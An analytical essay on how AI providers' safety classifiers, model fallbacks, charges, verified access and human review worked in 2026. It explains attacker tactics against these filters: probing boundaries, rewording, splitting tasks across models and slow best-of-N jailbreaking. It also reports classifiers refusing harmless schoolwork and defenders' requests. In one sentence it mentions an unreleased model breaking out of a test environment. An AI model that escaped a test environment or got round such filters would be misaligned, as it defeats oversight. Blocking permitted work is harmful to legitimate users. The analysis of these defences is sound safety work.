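His argument depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If it could have released Fable with a narrower margin and little extra risk, the fair comparison for a biologist is with that version, and the fallback is a real loss. Outsiders can't easily check this because they would need to know how many dangerous requests a narrower classifier would have missed. The formula also counts each answer separately, so it may understate the loss from a switch in the middle of a long task, when the second model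 has to continue work it did not plan.

### How often Fable 5 fell back

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, but some groups of users could still encounter fallbacks often. For example, if biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions involved a fallback compared with 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be about 4.6%. That would be consistent with Anthropic's figure, even though the specialists could rarely complete a session on the model they had chosen.

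Independent testers found that kind of concentration. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from several organisations that tested the model in June 2026. The anonymously published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026) reports a separate, small test of Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable's classifiers blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

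| What the testers asked | Share that Fable 5 did not answer itself |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam (long practical tasks) | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Exam questions in school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
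| Exam questions in computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Exam questions in virology | 11 of 15 |
| Exam questions in school biology | 15 of 15 |

The most striking result is for school biology, where one of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions, the true rate could be as low as about 82%, but that would still be very high for schoolwork. The result also fits Anthropic's statement that it was sending most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 until it had a more precise classifier. The overall figure of 36% means little, because it depends on which subjects the testers chose.

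Different questions probably explain the apparent contradiction between the two results for computer security. Vals AI's figure comes from its own benchmarks, while the anonymous test used multiple-choice textbook questions. A classifier designed to detect the writing of attack code would not be expected to flag multiple-choice questions about it.

### What the switches did to benchmark scores

Testers had to choose how to score flagged questions. If they let Opus 4.8 answer them, the score reflected a mixture of two models, but if they counted each refusal as a failure, it depended as much on the classifier as on the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switches in a separate log, so testers who read only the answers could miss them. Inspect, an open-source testing tool on the site of the UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), now has a fallback setting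 that lets testers choose between the two kinds of score.

Vals AI published Fable 5's scores with the fallback and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the model scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th. The difference comes from questions that Fable's classifiers stopped and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have stopped at least 37.6% of the test.

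These scores also give an estimate of how much harm a fallback spares honest users. Even if Fable would have answered every question correctly, handing some to Opus lowered the score by at most 6.8 percentage points, while refusing them lowered it by up to 44.4. So on this test, the fallback did at most about 15% as much harm as a hard block, somewhat less than the fifth assumed in the cost model.

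Exam questions can understate how much users lose when a fallback model answers, because Opus 4.8 could answer nearly all of them. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks that it completed without help, and Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8%. If those rates held for the flagged tasks, handing them to Opus 4.8 would lower the pass rate by 7 percentage points, while refusing them would lower it by 22.8, so the fallback would do about 31% as much harm as refusal. This estimate is rough because the flagged tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, but it suggests that wrongly flagged users lose more when their work is longer and more difficult.

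Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, allowed a cleaner comparison. It and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a difference in their scores should mostly reflect the safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to a gap of 5.1 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards, and paddo notes that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

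### Narrowing the filters

Anthropic released a better biology classifier in August 2026. Its staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

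The reduction in fallbacks mostly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand a lab result and students learning biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still led to a fallback, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

Most flags would still be incorrect after an 85% cut. In the worked example, if the classifier still caught the same 95 harmful requests, about one flag in eight would be correct. The incorrect flags would fall on a smaller group of people with a professional reason to ask.

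The reported improvement for cybersecurity is 60%, but accounts differ on what fell by that amount. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* (2026) reports a reduction in false positives. Kelly, who writes for a vendor of AI safeguards, quotes a narrower claim from Anthropic, that Claude Code users will see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cyber safeguards. An intervention can be correct, and a classifier that missed more attacks would also intervene less. Nearly all interventions are probably mistakes, so the two measures should be close in practice, but only interventions can be counted without judging each case.

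According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber skills, yet it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic counts only blocks it did not intend as false positives. This excludes harmless requests blocked within the safety margin, though the effect on the user is the same. Anyone comparing providers' false-positive rates therefore needs to know whether each provider counts these requests. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

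Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, keeps the same division. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public version. It directs organisations that need more than that version allows to Mythos, through verified access programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded.

### What an attacker gains from the fallback

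Suppose someone asks Fable 5.1 to write malware, and the system hands the request to Opus 4.8. Opus has its own safeguards and may well refuse. Even if it answers, the attacker has gained little, because they could have asked Opus 4.8 directly. This changes the earlier calculation, in which a wide fallback could increase harm by letting a weaker model answer 99 harmful requests. That danger is real if the weaker model is otherwise hard to obtain, but when it is already public, a hard block on the stronger model would only delay the attacker by a few seconds. Anthropic had already decided separately that Opus 4.8 was safe enough to offer.

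The argument has a gap, because the fallback model, Opus, receives the earlier conversation, including anything useful that Fable wrote before the flag. When the classifier interrupts an answer already on the user's screen, Opus also continues from Fable's unfinished text. Someone who went straight to Opus would have neither. The classifier should stop the answer before it becomes dangerous, but on a hard problem the most valuable part may be the choice of approach, which often comes first.

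Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt raised a more general objection in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). An attacker can divide a harmful task between two models, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses less. Together the models may complete a task that neither would complete alone. Fallbacks did not create this problem, since anyone can copy text from one model to another, but an automatic handover saves attackers that step.

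The objection matters most for testing. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. For that test, Anthropic ran Fable in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, and it did not try to evade the safeguards. The result shows that the classifiers recognised the tasks, but it does not show what Fable and Opus could have done together. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A system with a fallback can therefore be only as robust as its weaker model.

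A better test would give the same attackers two systems, Fable with its fallback and Opus alone. Equal progress with both would mean that the fallback gives them no extra help. If they got further with Fable, the difference would measure how much Fable's work before the handoff helped them, plus anything its classifiers missed.

Switching to the fallback model reveals that a request was flagged, as a hard block does, and developers also receive the flag's category. The category seldom helps, since a person asking for malware already knows which classifier they triggered, but it could help someone whose long prompt touches on several subjects. Keeping the conversation on the fallback model doesn't hinder probing, because an attacker can start a new conversation, or leave out the fallback setting and get a plain refusal each time.

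Anthropic's help page suggests that users edit their previous message before going back to Fable, because the original wording would probably trigger another switch. It is hard to give this advice to legitimate users, such as toxicologists, without also helping attackers, who reword requests to find the classifier's boundary. Anthropic's main countermeasure at the level of single requests is to charge for some of the refusals.

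### Why requests for the model's reasoning get no fallback

For one kind of request, Anthropic went back from a fallback to a hard block. A Claude model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a competitor could use that text to train another model. Anthropic never gives developers the raw text, only a summary or nothing, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If developers have to send the reasoning back to continue a conversation, Anthropic encrypts it. Some people try to get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer.

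When Fable 5 launched, requests flagged for distillation went to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their reasoning outright, and by November 2026 Anthropic's developer guide recommended no fallback model for such requests. The help page for the Opus models states the rule without explaining it, but the cost model suggests a reason.

A fallback limits harm when the weaker model lacks the dangerous knowledge. It wouldn't stop a competitor from collecting reasoning to train on, because a slightly weaker model's reasoning is still good training material. The competitor collects reasoning in bulk and doesn't depend on any single answer, so a fallback would supply a usable example for every flagged request. Opus 5 also blocks these requests when users send them directly, so handing them to Opus 5 would make little sense.

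Honest users need a fallback less here than a toxicologist does. Most of those flagged are developers whose instructions ask for a "reasoning" section in each answer. They can ask for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead, or turn on the official summary, and keep using the stronger model. With an automatic fallback, their product might run on a weaker model for months because of one line they could have changed in a minute. Anthropic also measured few false positives in this category as of September 2026. A hard block therefore does little harm to honest users, while a fallback would still give a competitor much of what it wanted.

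## Deployed systems: extra checks, charges and verified access

The content of a request mainly determines whether it falls back to a weaker model, but other responses depend on who sent it and how often the provider has flagged that account. OpenAI puts accounts with many flags under extra checks, Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks, and both companies loosen their filters for people whose identity and work they have verified. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' documentation, which describes how these measures are supposed to work but seldom how they affect attackers.

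### Holding an answer for a second check

OpenAI introduced its additional safety checks for biology and cybersecurity with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the mechanism, which Astra also uses. Classifiers read the model's activations while it writes. If they find signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check judges the content, then either continues the answer or blocks it.

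OpenAI also scans all conversations in two stages. A fast classifier decides whether the content concerns one of the risky subjects, and a slower reasoning model examines anything that does. The reasoning model blocks high-risk answers, which for ordinary users include help troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Because the fast classifier sorts by subject rather than danger, nearly everything a biologist asks could reach the slower model. That may explain why a diabetes researcher complained in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that Astra paused for extra thought at every turn.

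A pause matters little if the second system then gets the answer right. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra's biology safeguards for OpenAI, found that they refused 82.9% of the requests it thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%. SecureBio's test questions are not a sample of ordinary traffic, and the figures include refusals by the model itself, so users won't necessarily see the same rates. But the increase in refusals of harmless requests fits what OpenAI had told users to expect. Two days before the release, its *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended.

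### When repeated flags slow down every request

Either a single risky request or an account's recent history can trigger a check. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that if an account sent many potentially risky requests, all its requests to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra could temporarily face checks, whatever their subject. Activity in Codex could lead to checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. The checks would stop once the account's recent activity had calmed down, and new risky requests would extend them.

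Checking every request instead of only flagged ones can multiply the delay for an honest user. Suppose each check takes ten seconds, and a programmer's coding agent sends 1,000 harmless requests a week, five of which are wrongly flagged. Checking only those five adds 50 seconds of waiting a week, while checking all 1,000 adds almost three hours.

Using an account's history has a statistical basis, because flags are more often correct where harmful requests are more common. If past flags identify accounts with a much higher share of harmful requests, a provider has good reason to examine those accounts more closely. But one person's false flags are not independent. A virologist whose vocabulary triggers the classifier on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, so ten flags on that account may be hardly better evidence of danger than one.

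Running checks on every request also reveals less to someone probing the filter. The notice no longer exposes the first classifier's boundary, so the prober learns from each request only whether the answer got through. However, the prober still learns that the account has attracted attention, and may open another.

Users who didn't want to wait could retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that did not use these checks. OpenAI's other safeguards still applied. Unlike an automatic fallback, this let users choose. They might accept the weaker model for tidying a spreadsheet but wait for the stronger one when finishing a difficult program.

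By late July, OpenAI had shortened its help page, which no longer mentioned the account-wide checks or the option to retry on Luna. It is unclear whether OpenAI had dropped these measures or only stopped describing them. Account history still mattered in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### A stricter boundary for higher-risk accounts

An account's history can change how Astra itself answers. OpenAI trained Astra with two refusal boundaries and turns on the stricter one for accounts it assesses as higher risk. In cybersecurity, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard one allows. In biology, it replaces full answers with safe completions for a wider range of dual-use questions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among Astra's main defences against jailbreaks.

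OpenAI trains both boundaries in advance, so it can switch a single account from one to the other immediately, without retraining the model. It reports a score of 0.977 out of 1 for safe answers under the stricter biology boundary. That score does not measure how often a biologist wrongly placed under the stricter boundary would have harmless questions refused.

A boundary that moves is harder to find. Suppose Astra normally refuses everything past position 700 on the line of 1,000, but refuses everything past 500 once an account counts as higher risk. An attacker whose search draws enough flags to trigger the switch will find the boundary at 500, which is of little use on a clean account. To find the boundary at 700, they have to search more slowly to draw fewer flags, or divide the search among several accounts.

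For an honest penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its own systems), the switch means refusals on work that colleagues can do with the same model. If OpenAI doesn't tell the tester about the switch, it comes close to a hidden response, because the tester can't distinguish a restriction on the account from the model's ordinary refusals. OpenAI can also respond to a risky account by prompting the user to apply for verified access, which at least gives a legitimate tester a way to seek access.

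### Charging for blocked requests

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. Bricken and colleagues described this as one way to keep fallbacks from costing customers money. According to Anthropic's developer guide at the time, these requests did not count against rate limits either, so someone could send them to probe the filter without paying or using up their allowance. Debenedetti and colleagues' measure of an attack's cost assumes that flagged queries cost more than others, but under Anthropic's June rule, queries blocked before any output cost less.

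By September, Anthropic had started charging for early blocks in biology, distillation and the development of frontier AI models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false positives were rarest in these three categories. Early blocks in cybersecurity stayed free.

Since an early block produces no output, the charge covers only what the user sent:

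charge = blocked requests × input tokens per request × price per token

Assume, for illustration, a price of $10 per million input tokens. At another price, every amount below changes in proportion.

| What the classifier blocks | June rule | September rule, biology | September rule, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| One honest question of 1,000 tokens | $0 | $0.01 | $0 |
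| One honest question with a 100,000-token document attached | $0 | $1 | $0 |

The burden on honest users is light. If the 5,000 false positives in the worked example were all short biology questions, the people who sent them would pay $50 in total. An attacker running an automated search with 100,000 probes would pay $1,000.

Still, $1,000 won't stop a well-funded group, and the charge barely affects an efficient attacker, since the ten-query search described earlier would cost at most ten cents. A blocked request also remains cheaper than an answered one, because the customer pays nothing for output. The September rule therefore removes a discount on flagged queries without adding a penalty. It should have the most effect on crude attacks that try huge numbers of variations, although an attacker using a stolen account pays nothing under either rule. Anthropic's documentation gives the aim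 of the charge but no figures on whether attacks declined.

The charge also depends on how much text a user sends, which has little to do with how suspicious they are. A pharmacologist who attaches a long paper pays 100 times as much for a blocked request as someone who sends a short message to probe the classifier. If the system automatically falls back to another model, the pharmacologist pays for both the blocked request and the answer, which is charged at the other model's rates.

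Anthropic did not count deliberate blocks within the safety margin as false positives for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter. If it does the same in biology, a low false-positive rate may not protect specialists either, because a virologist could pay for repeated blocks that are not counted as mistakes.

### What verification changes

The reasoning about base rates also supports loosening the filter for users with verified access while keeping it tight for everyone else. Suppose that checking people's identity and work reduces the share of harmful requests from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Only one in 5,300 flags from the classifier in the worked example would then be correct, so blocking verified users because of a flag would make little sense.

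Verification also makes account limits more effective, because a passport or a registered company is hard to replace. But it also makes verified accounts worth stealing, since a thief gets the looser filter without needing a jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes attackers who take over trusted identities.

OpenAI began its cybersecurity programme as a pilot in February 2026, so that defenders would get its strongest models and tools first. Anthropic's programme, which had a single level of access until October, now has three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows, as of early December:

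| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

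Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also has to prove its standing, for example with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

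Many of Anthropic's requirements protect the account after approval. Organisations applying for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From December 15, they must stop using long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks on staff and limits on outgoing network traffic.

OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue, for most defensive work, and Red, for advanced authorised testing. What each tier unlocks depends on the model. These were OpenAI's rules at the end of November:

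| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher who passes every check gets fewer refusals on older models but the same filter as everyone else on the newest ones. Approved users also have to turn Daybreak on in Codex, where it is off by default, which keeps the looser filter from applying to work that doesn't need it.

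### What verified users can and cannot do

OpenAI measured the effect of Daybreak Blue on the tasks that the models completed, which is rare evidence of what verified access is worth to honest users. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports these completion rates:

| Task | Standard safeguards | With Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit to prove that a vulnerability is real | 2.4% | 92% |
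| Red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Without verification, Astra was almost useless for confirming vulnerabilities; with it, the model usually succeeded. With Blue, Astra reached 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. It fully completed only 3.5% of a separate test that includes requests outside Blue's scope, so the looser filter did not allow every request. OpenAI published these figures in September, but under the rules from the end of November, a customer needs Red to get fewer refusals on Astra. The tests also assumed an honest user and did not measure how easily a criminal could pass verification or take over an approved account.

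Some uses are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it fails), extortion, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Its cybersecurity tiers leave the biology filter unchanged. OpenAI forbids testing systems without the owner's permission. Neither company lets approved customers automatically extend their access to their clients, since an unverified person could then use it. Anthropic separately approves some services for clients, such as those in which the customer's staff operate the model and clients see only a finished report.

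Both companies also warn that some requests from approved users will still be blocked. OpenAI tells customers that even with Daybreak on, an ambiguous request may be refused, delayed or sent to a weaker model.

Biology programmes are narrower. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research admits only vetted organisations, and Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also serves organisations doing their own research and development. In August, before that programme was widely available, Anthropic offered academic laboratories subsidised accounts in *Expanding support for scientists*, but still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models.

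### Objections from the people affected

An engineer's blog post, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), makes most of the common complaints about verified access. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that changing one line would fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to hand over identity documents and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm the flaw and help fix it.

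Anthropic's rules let anyone patch known problems without verification, so this block was probably a mistake. The engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against the product. Anthropic reserves that kind of work for verified users, although a small company has as much reason to do it as a security firm does.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set a target of seven business days for all applications. The target for Defense Access is now two days. Even that is too long for someone whose systems are already under attack, so a company has to apply before it needs the access. OpenAI's process could be harsher. As of August, applicants who failed verification could neither retry nor appeal, and OpenAI had removed some individuals' Blue access because of a technical error in its own checks. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but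 did not promise to restore their access.

Users worried as soon as Anthropic began asking for identity documents in April, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says in *Identity verification* that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents, and that Anthropic can view the records but doesn't copy the images or train models on them. This limits what Anthropic does with a passport scan, but Persona still holds the scan, so users have to trust both companies.

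Data retention is a further obstacle for firms with confidential code. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations whose contracts barred the company from keeping their data. Anthropic now accepts some of them under an exemption and plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in storage they control.

Biologists' more basic complaint is that they can't apply at all. On OpenAI's forum, a virologist in Taiwan describes paying for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. The filter blocked the virologist's question about whether acidity changes inside infected cells. A doctoral student in immunology suggests checking individual researchers' identity, transcripts, grant applications and publications every year. That would let in a larger number of honest scientists, but an academic record can't show what someone will do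 next. An institution can at least supervise its staff and answer for them. The present rule puts the burden on scientists at poorer institutions, who may be no more dangerous than their colleagues elsewhere.

The broadest objection is that safeguards slow defenders down while criminals use models without them. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group, Talos, makes this argument in *The safety penalty*. His main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, the company switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which delayed its response. Few companies could have switched as easily, so Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted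 one ready.

Bianco's argument is strongest for work that open-weight models already do well, such as explaining a piece of malware. Blocking such work slows defenders but barely hinders attackers, who can get the same help elsewhere. The argument is weaker where the restricted model is clearly better. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. If open-weight models can't yet do that, the filter denies attackers help they can't get elsewhere, which may justify delaying defenders. The filter therefore needs to loosen as open-weight models catch up, or it will delay defenders with little effect on attackers.

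## Operational records: human review and delayed enforcement

Extra checks, charges and account tiers mostly operate without anyone reading a conversation, but some flags need human review. A crime novelist and someone planning a murder can send nearly the same message, and a reviewer may need the rest of the conversation or a month of the account's history to tell them apart. Reading that much is slow, so reviewers often decide after the model has answered, when they can act only against the account.

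### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review queue behind ChatGPT. Software first scans conversations using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with known prohibited ones. When the software flags an account or conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation, and reviews the account's activity over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. If an offence warrants a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

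Cases that suggest serious violence get a longer investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. If staff conclude that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most cases end with a milder action. OpenAI can send a warning that leaves the account working, suspend the account temporarily, or close it permanently. Users can appeal any of the three through a link in the notification email.

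### Why a queue has to rank and sample

The classifier in the opening example raised 5,095 flags per million requests. At three minutes each, which is quick for reading a conversation in context, reviewing them all would take about 255 hours, or more than 42 days for one person doing six hours of careful reading a day. A service with a billion requests a day would need over 42,000 reviewers working every day, and they would spend 98% of their time reading harmless conversations.

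Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a growing backlog. Suppose the million requests arrive every day and the reviewers can work a total of 240 hours a day instead of the 255 needed. They fall behind by 300 flags a day. After a month, 9,000 flags are waiting, and a new one waits almost two days for review.

Providers therefore have to choose what to read first. Ranking by the classifier's score alone would put a near-certain spammer ahead of a 2% chance of a nerve agent. A more sensible ranking would use:

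priority = probability that the flag is correct × harm if nobody acts × share of that harm a prompt decision would prevent

The last factor matters because some cases can wait. If a user got an answer a week ago and hasn't used the account since, reviewing the account today may be no more useful than reviewing it in a few days.

If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of the 5,095 flags, a random selection would include about 19 of the 95 harmful requests. With a good ranking that puts 70 of the harmful requests in the first 1,000, they would find more than three times as many in the same 50 hours. They would also read 930 harmless requests, instead of the 5,000 they would read if they reviewed every flag, so thousands of honest users would not have a stranger read their conversations.

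But the other 25 harmful requests are among the 4,095 that nobody opens, so if the ranking consistently misses some kind of harmful request, the reviewers will never notice. To catch this, they can also read a random sample of the 4,095. A sample of 200 takes ten hours to read and would contain about one of the 25 on average. About three times in ten it would contain none, so a provider has to combine samples from many days to estimate how many harmful requests the ranking misses.

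One confirmed flag is weak grounds for closing an account, because reviewers also make mistakes and harmful requests are rare even among those flagged. Suppose reviewers read all 5,095 flags and correctly judge 95% of both the harmful and the harmless requests. They would confirm 90 of the 95 harmful requests and also 250 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so nearly three in four confirmed flags would be wrong. If each confirmed flag closed an account, 250 honest users would lose theirs. If half of them appealed to a second, equally accurate reviewer who judged independently, about 119 would get their accounts back and 131 would not, mostly because they never appealed.

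### How OpenAI suspends developers

Under its cybersecurity rules for developers using its API, OpenAI mostly assesses an account's traffic as a whole. OpenAI says that if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the developer may temporarily lose access to the models with the strongest cyber skills while the company reviews the activity. A developer who thinks this was a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

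In the older process for GPT-5, which mainly concerns biology and chemistry, the seven days are instead a warning period before an organisation loses access. An honest laboratory would much prefer this process because it has a week to find out which of its programs is causing the flags before it is cut off, but an attacker would also prefer it for the extra week of access.

Many developers run products with thousands of users, and one user's misuse can cause all of them to lose service. To prevent this, a developer can use a few lines of code to attach a safety identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. OpenAI can then cut off only the person responsible, and under the cybersecurity rules it does so only after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the developer's entire organisation.

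An identifier helps only if OpenAI can reverse mistaken blocks. In June 2026, OpenAI told developers that it could not yet unblock an individual identifier blocked over GPT-5. It also asked developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A biology student blocked by mistake in someone else's app would have had no official way to regain access, even with a strong appeal.

### Why later review needs records

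Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, OpenAI's cybersecurity rules also include blocks on individual requests, which can take effect partway through an answer. This is probably because reviewers can't go back later to work out what a series of odd requests was for. OpenAI can evidently still count flags, since it may also suspend these customers when suspicious activity passes a threshold, but it has to judge the content of each request while processing it.

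A bank that insists on privacy for its security team therefore gets more hard blocks. A competing bank that lets OpenAI keep its records for the standard period of up to 30 days may hear nothing about the same request unless a pattern builds up.

Anthropic went further in June 2026 and made storage a condition of using its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires records to be kept for 30 days for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, even for businesses that had zero-retention agreements for older models. One of Anthropic's reasons is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. Each attempt may look like an ordinary near miss, but stored records make 300 near-identical prompts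 in a row easy to recognise.

Anthropic also uses the records to find and reduce false positives, which can help honest users. By default, no employee can read the records. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

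An attacker could also exploit a 30-day window by working slowly. If they spread the 300 variations over ten months, any one window would contain only about 30, unless flags had kept earlier ones in storage.

Many companies in regulated industries could not accept the rule because they have to control who sees legal files, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety. Both providers responded with systems that analyse stored traffic without their own staff reading it. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. Until then, its checks for zero-retention customers had judged each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic described its system in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and planned to roll it out in the autumn.

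| Arrangement | Where the records are | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere | Nobody |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption key | The customer |
| Anthropic, June 2026 rule | With Anthropic or a cloud provider, for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
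| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage | The customer's staff |

The two newer systems differ in who acts on a flag. OpenAI receives the type and severity of the problem, but not the text, and can use them to decide whether to restrict the account. Under Anthropic's plan, the flags go to the customer, whose staff handle them. That should work well against a rogue employee or a thief using stolen passwords, because the customer wants to catch them and knows what normal work looks like. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, so the plan depends heavily on which companies Anthropic accepts.

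OpenAI's approach makes appeals harder because a reviewer who sees only "cybersecurity, high severity" can't tell a real attack from an authorised test. The customer therefore has to hand over some of the text it wanted to keep private. As an exception to its privacy promise, OpenAI also reserves the right to notify a particular customer that it will store and read flagged content if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

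Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention while its system was not ready. By its reasoning, this made attacks spread over many sessions harder to detect at those customers for several months.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). About 25 other people were injured.

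OpenAI had closed one of her ChatGPT accounts eight months earlier. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, according to O'Leary (2026), they saw no credible and imminent planning, which was the threshold at the time.

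The decision may have been contested inside the company. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered a referral. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity, some wanted to contact the police, and the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

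The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who came back, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

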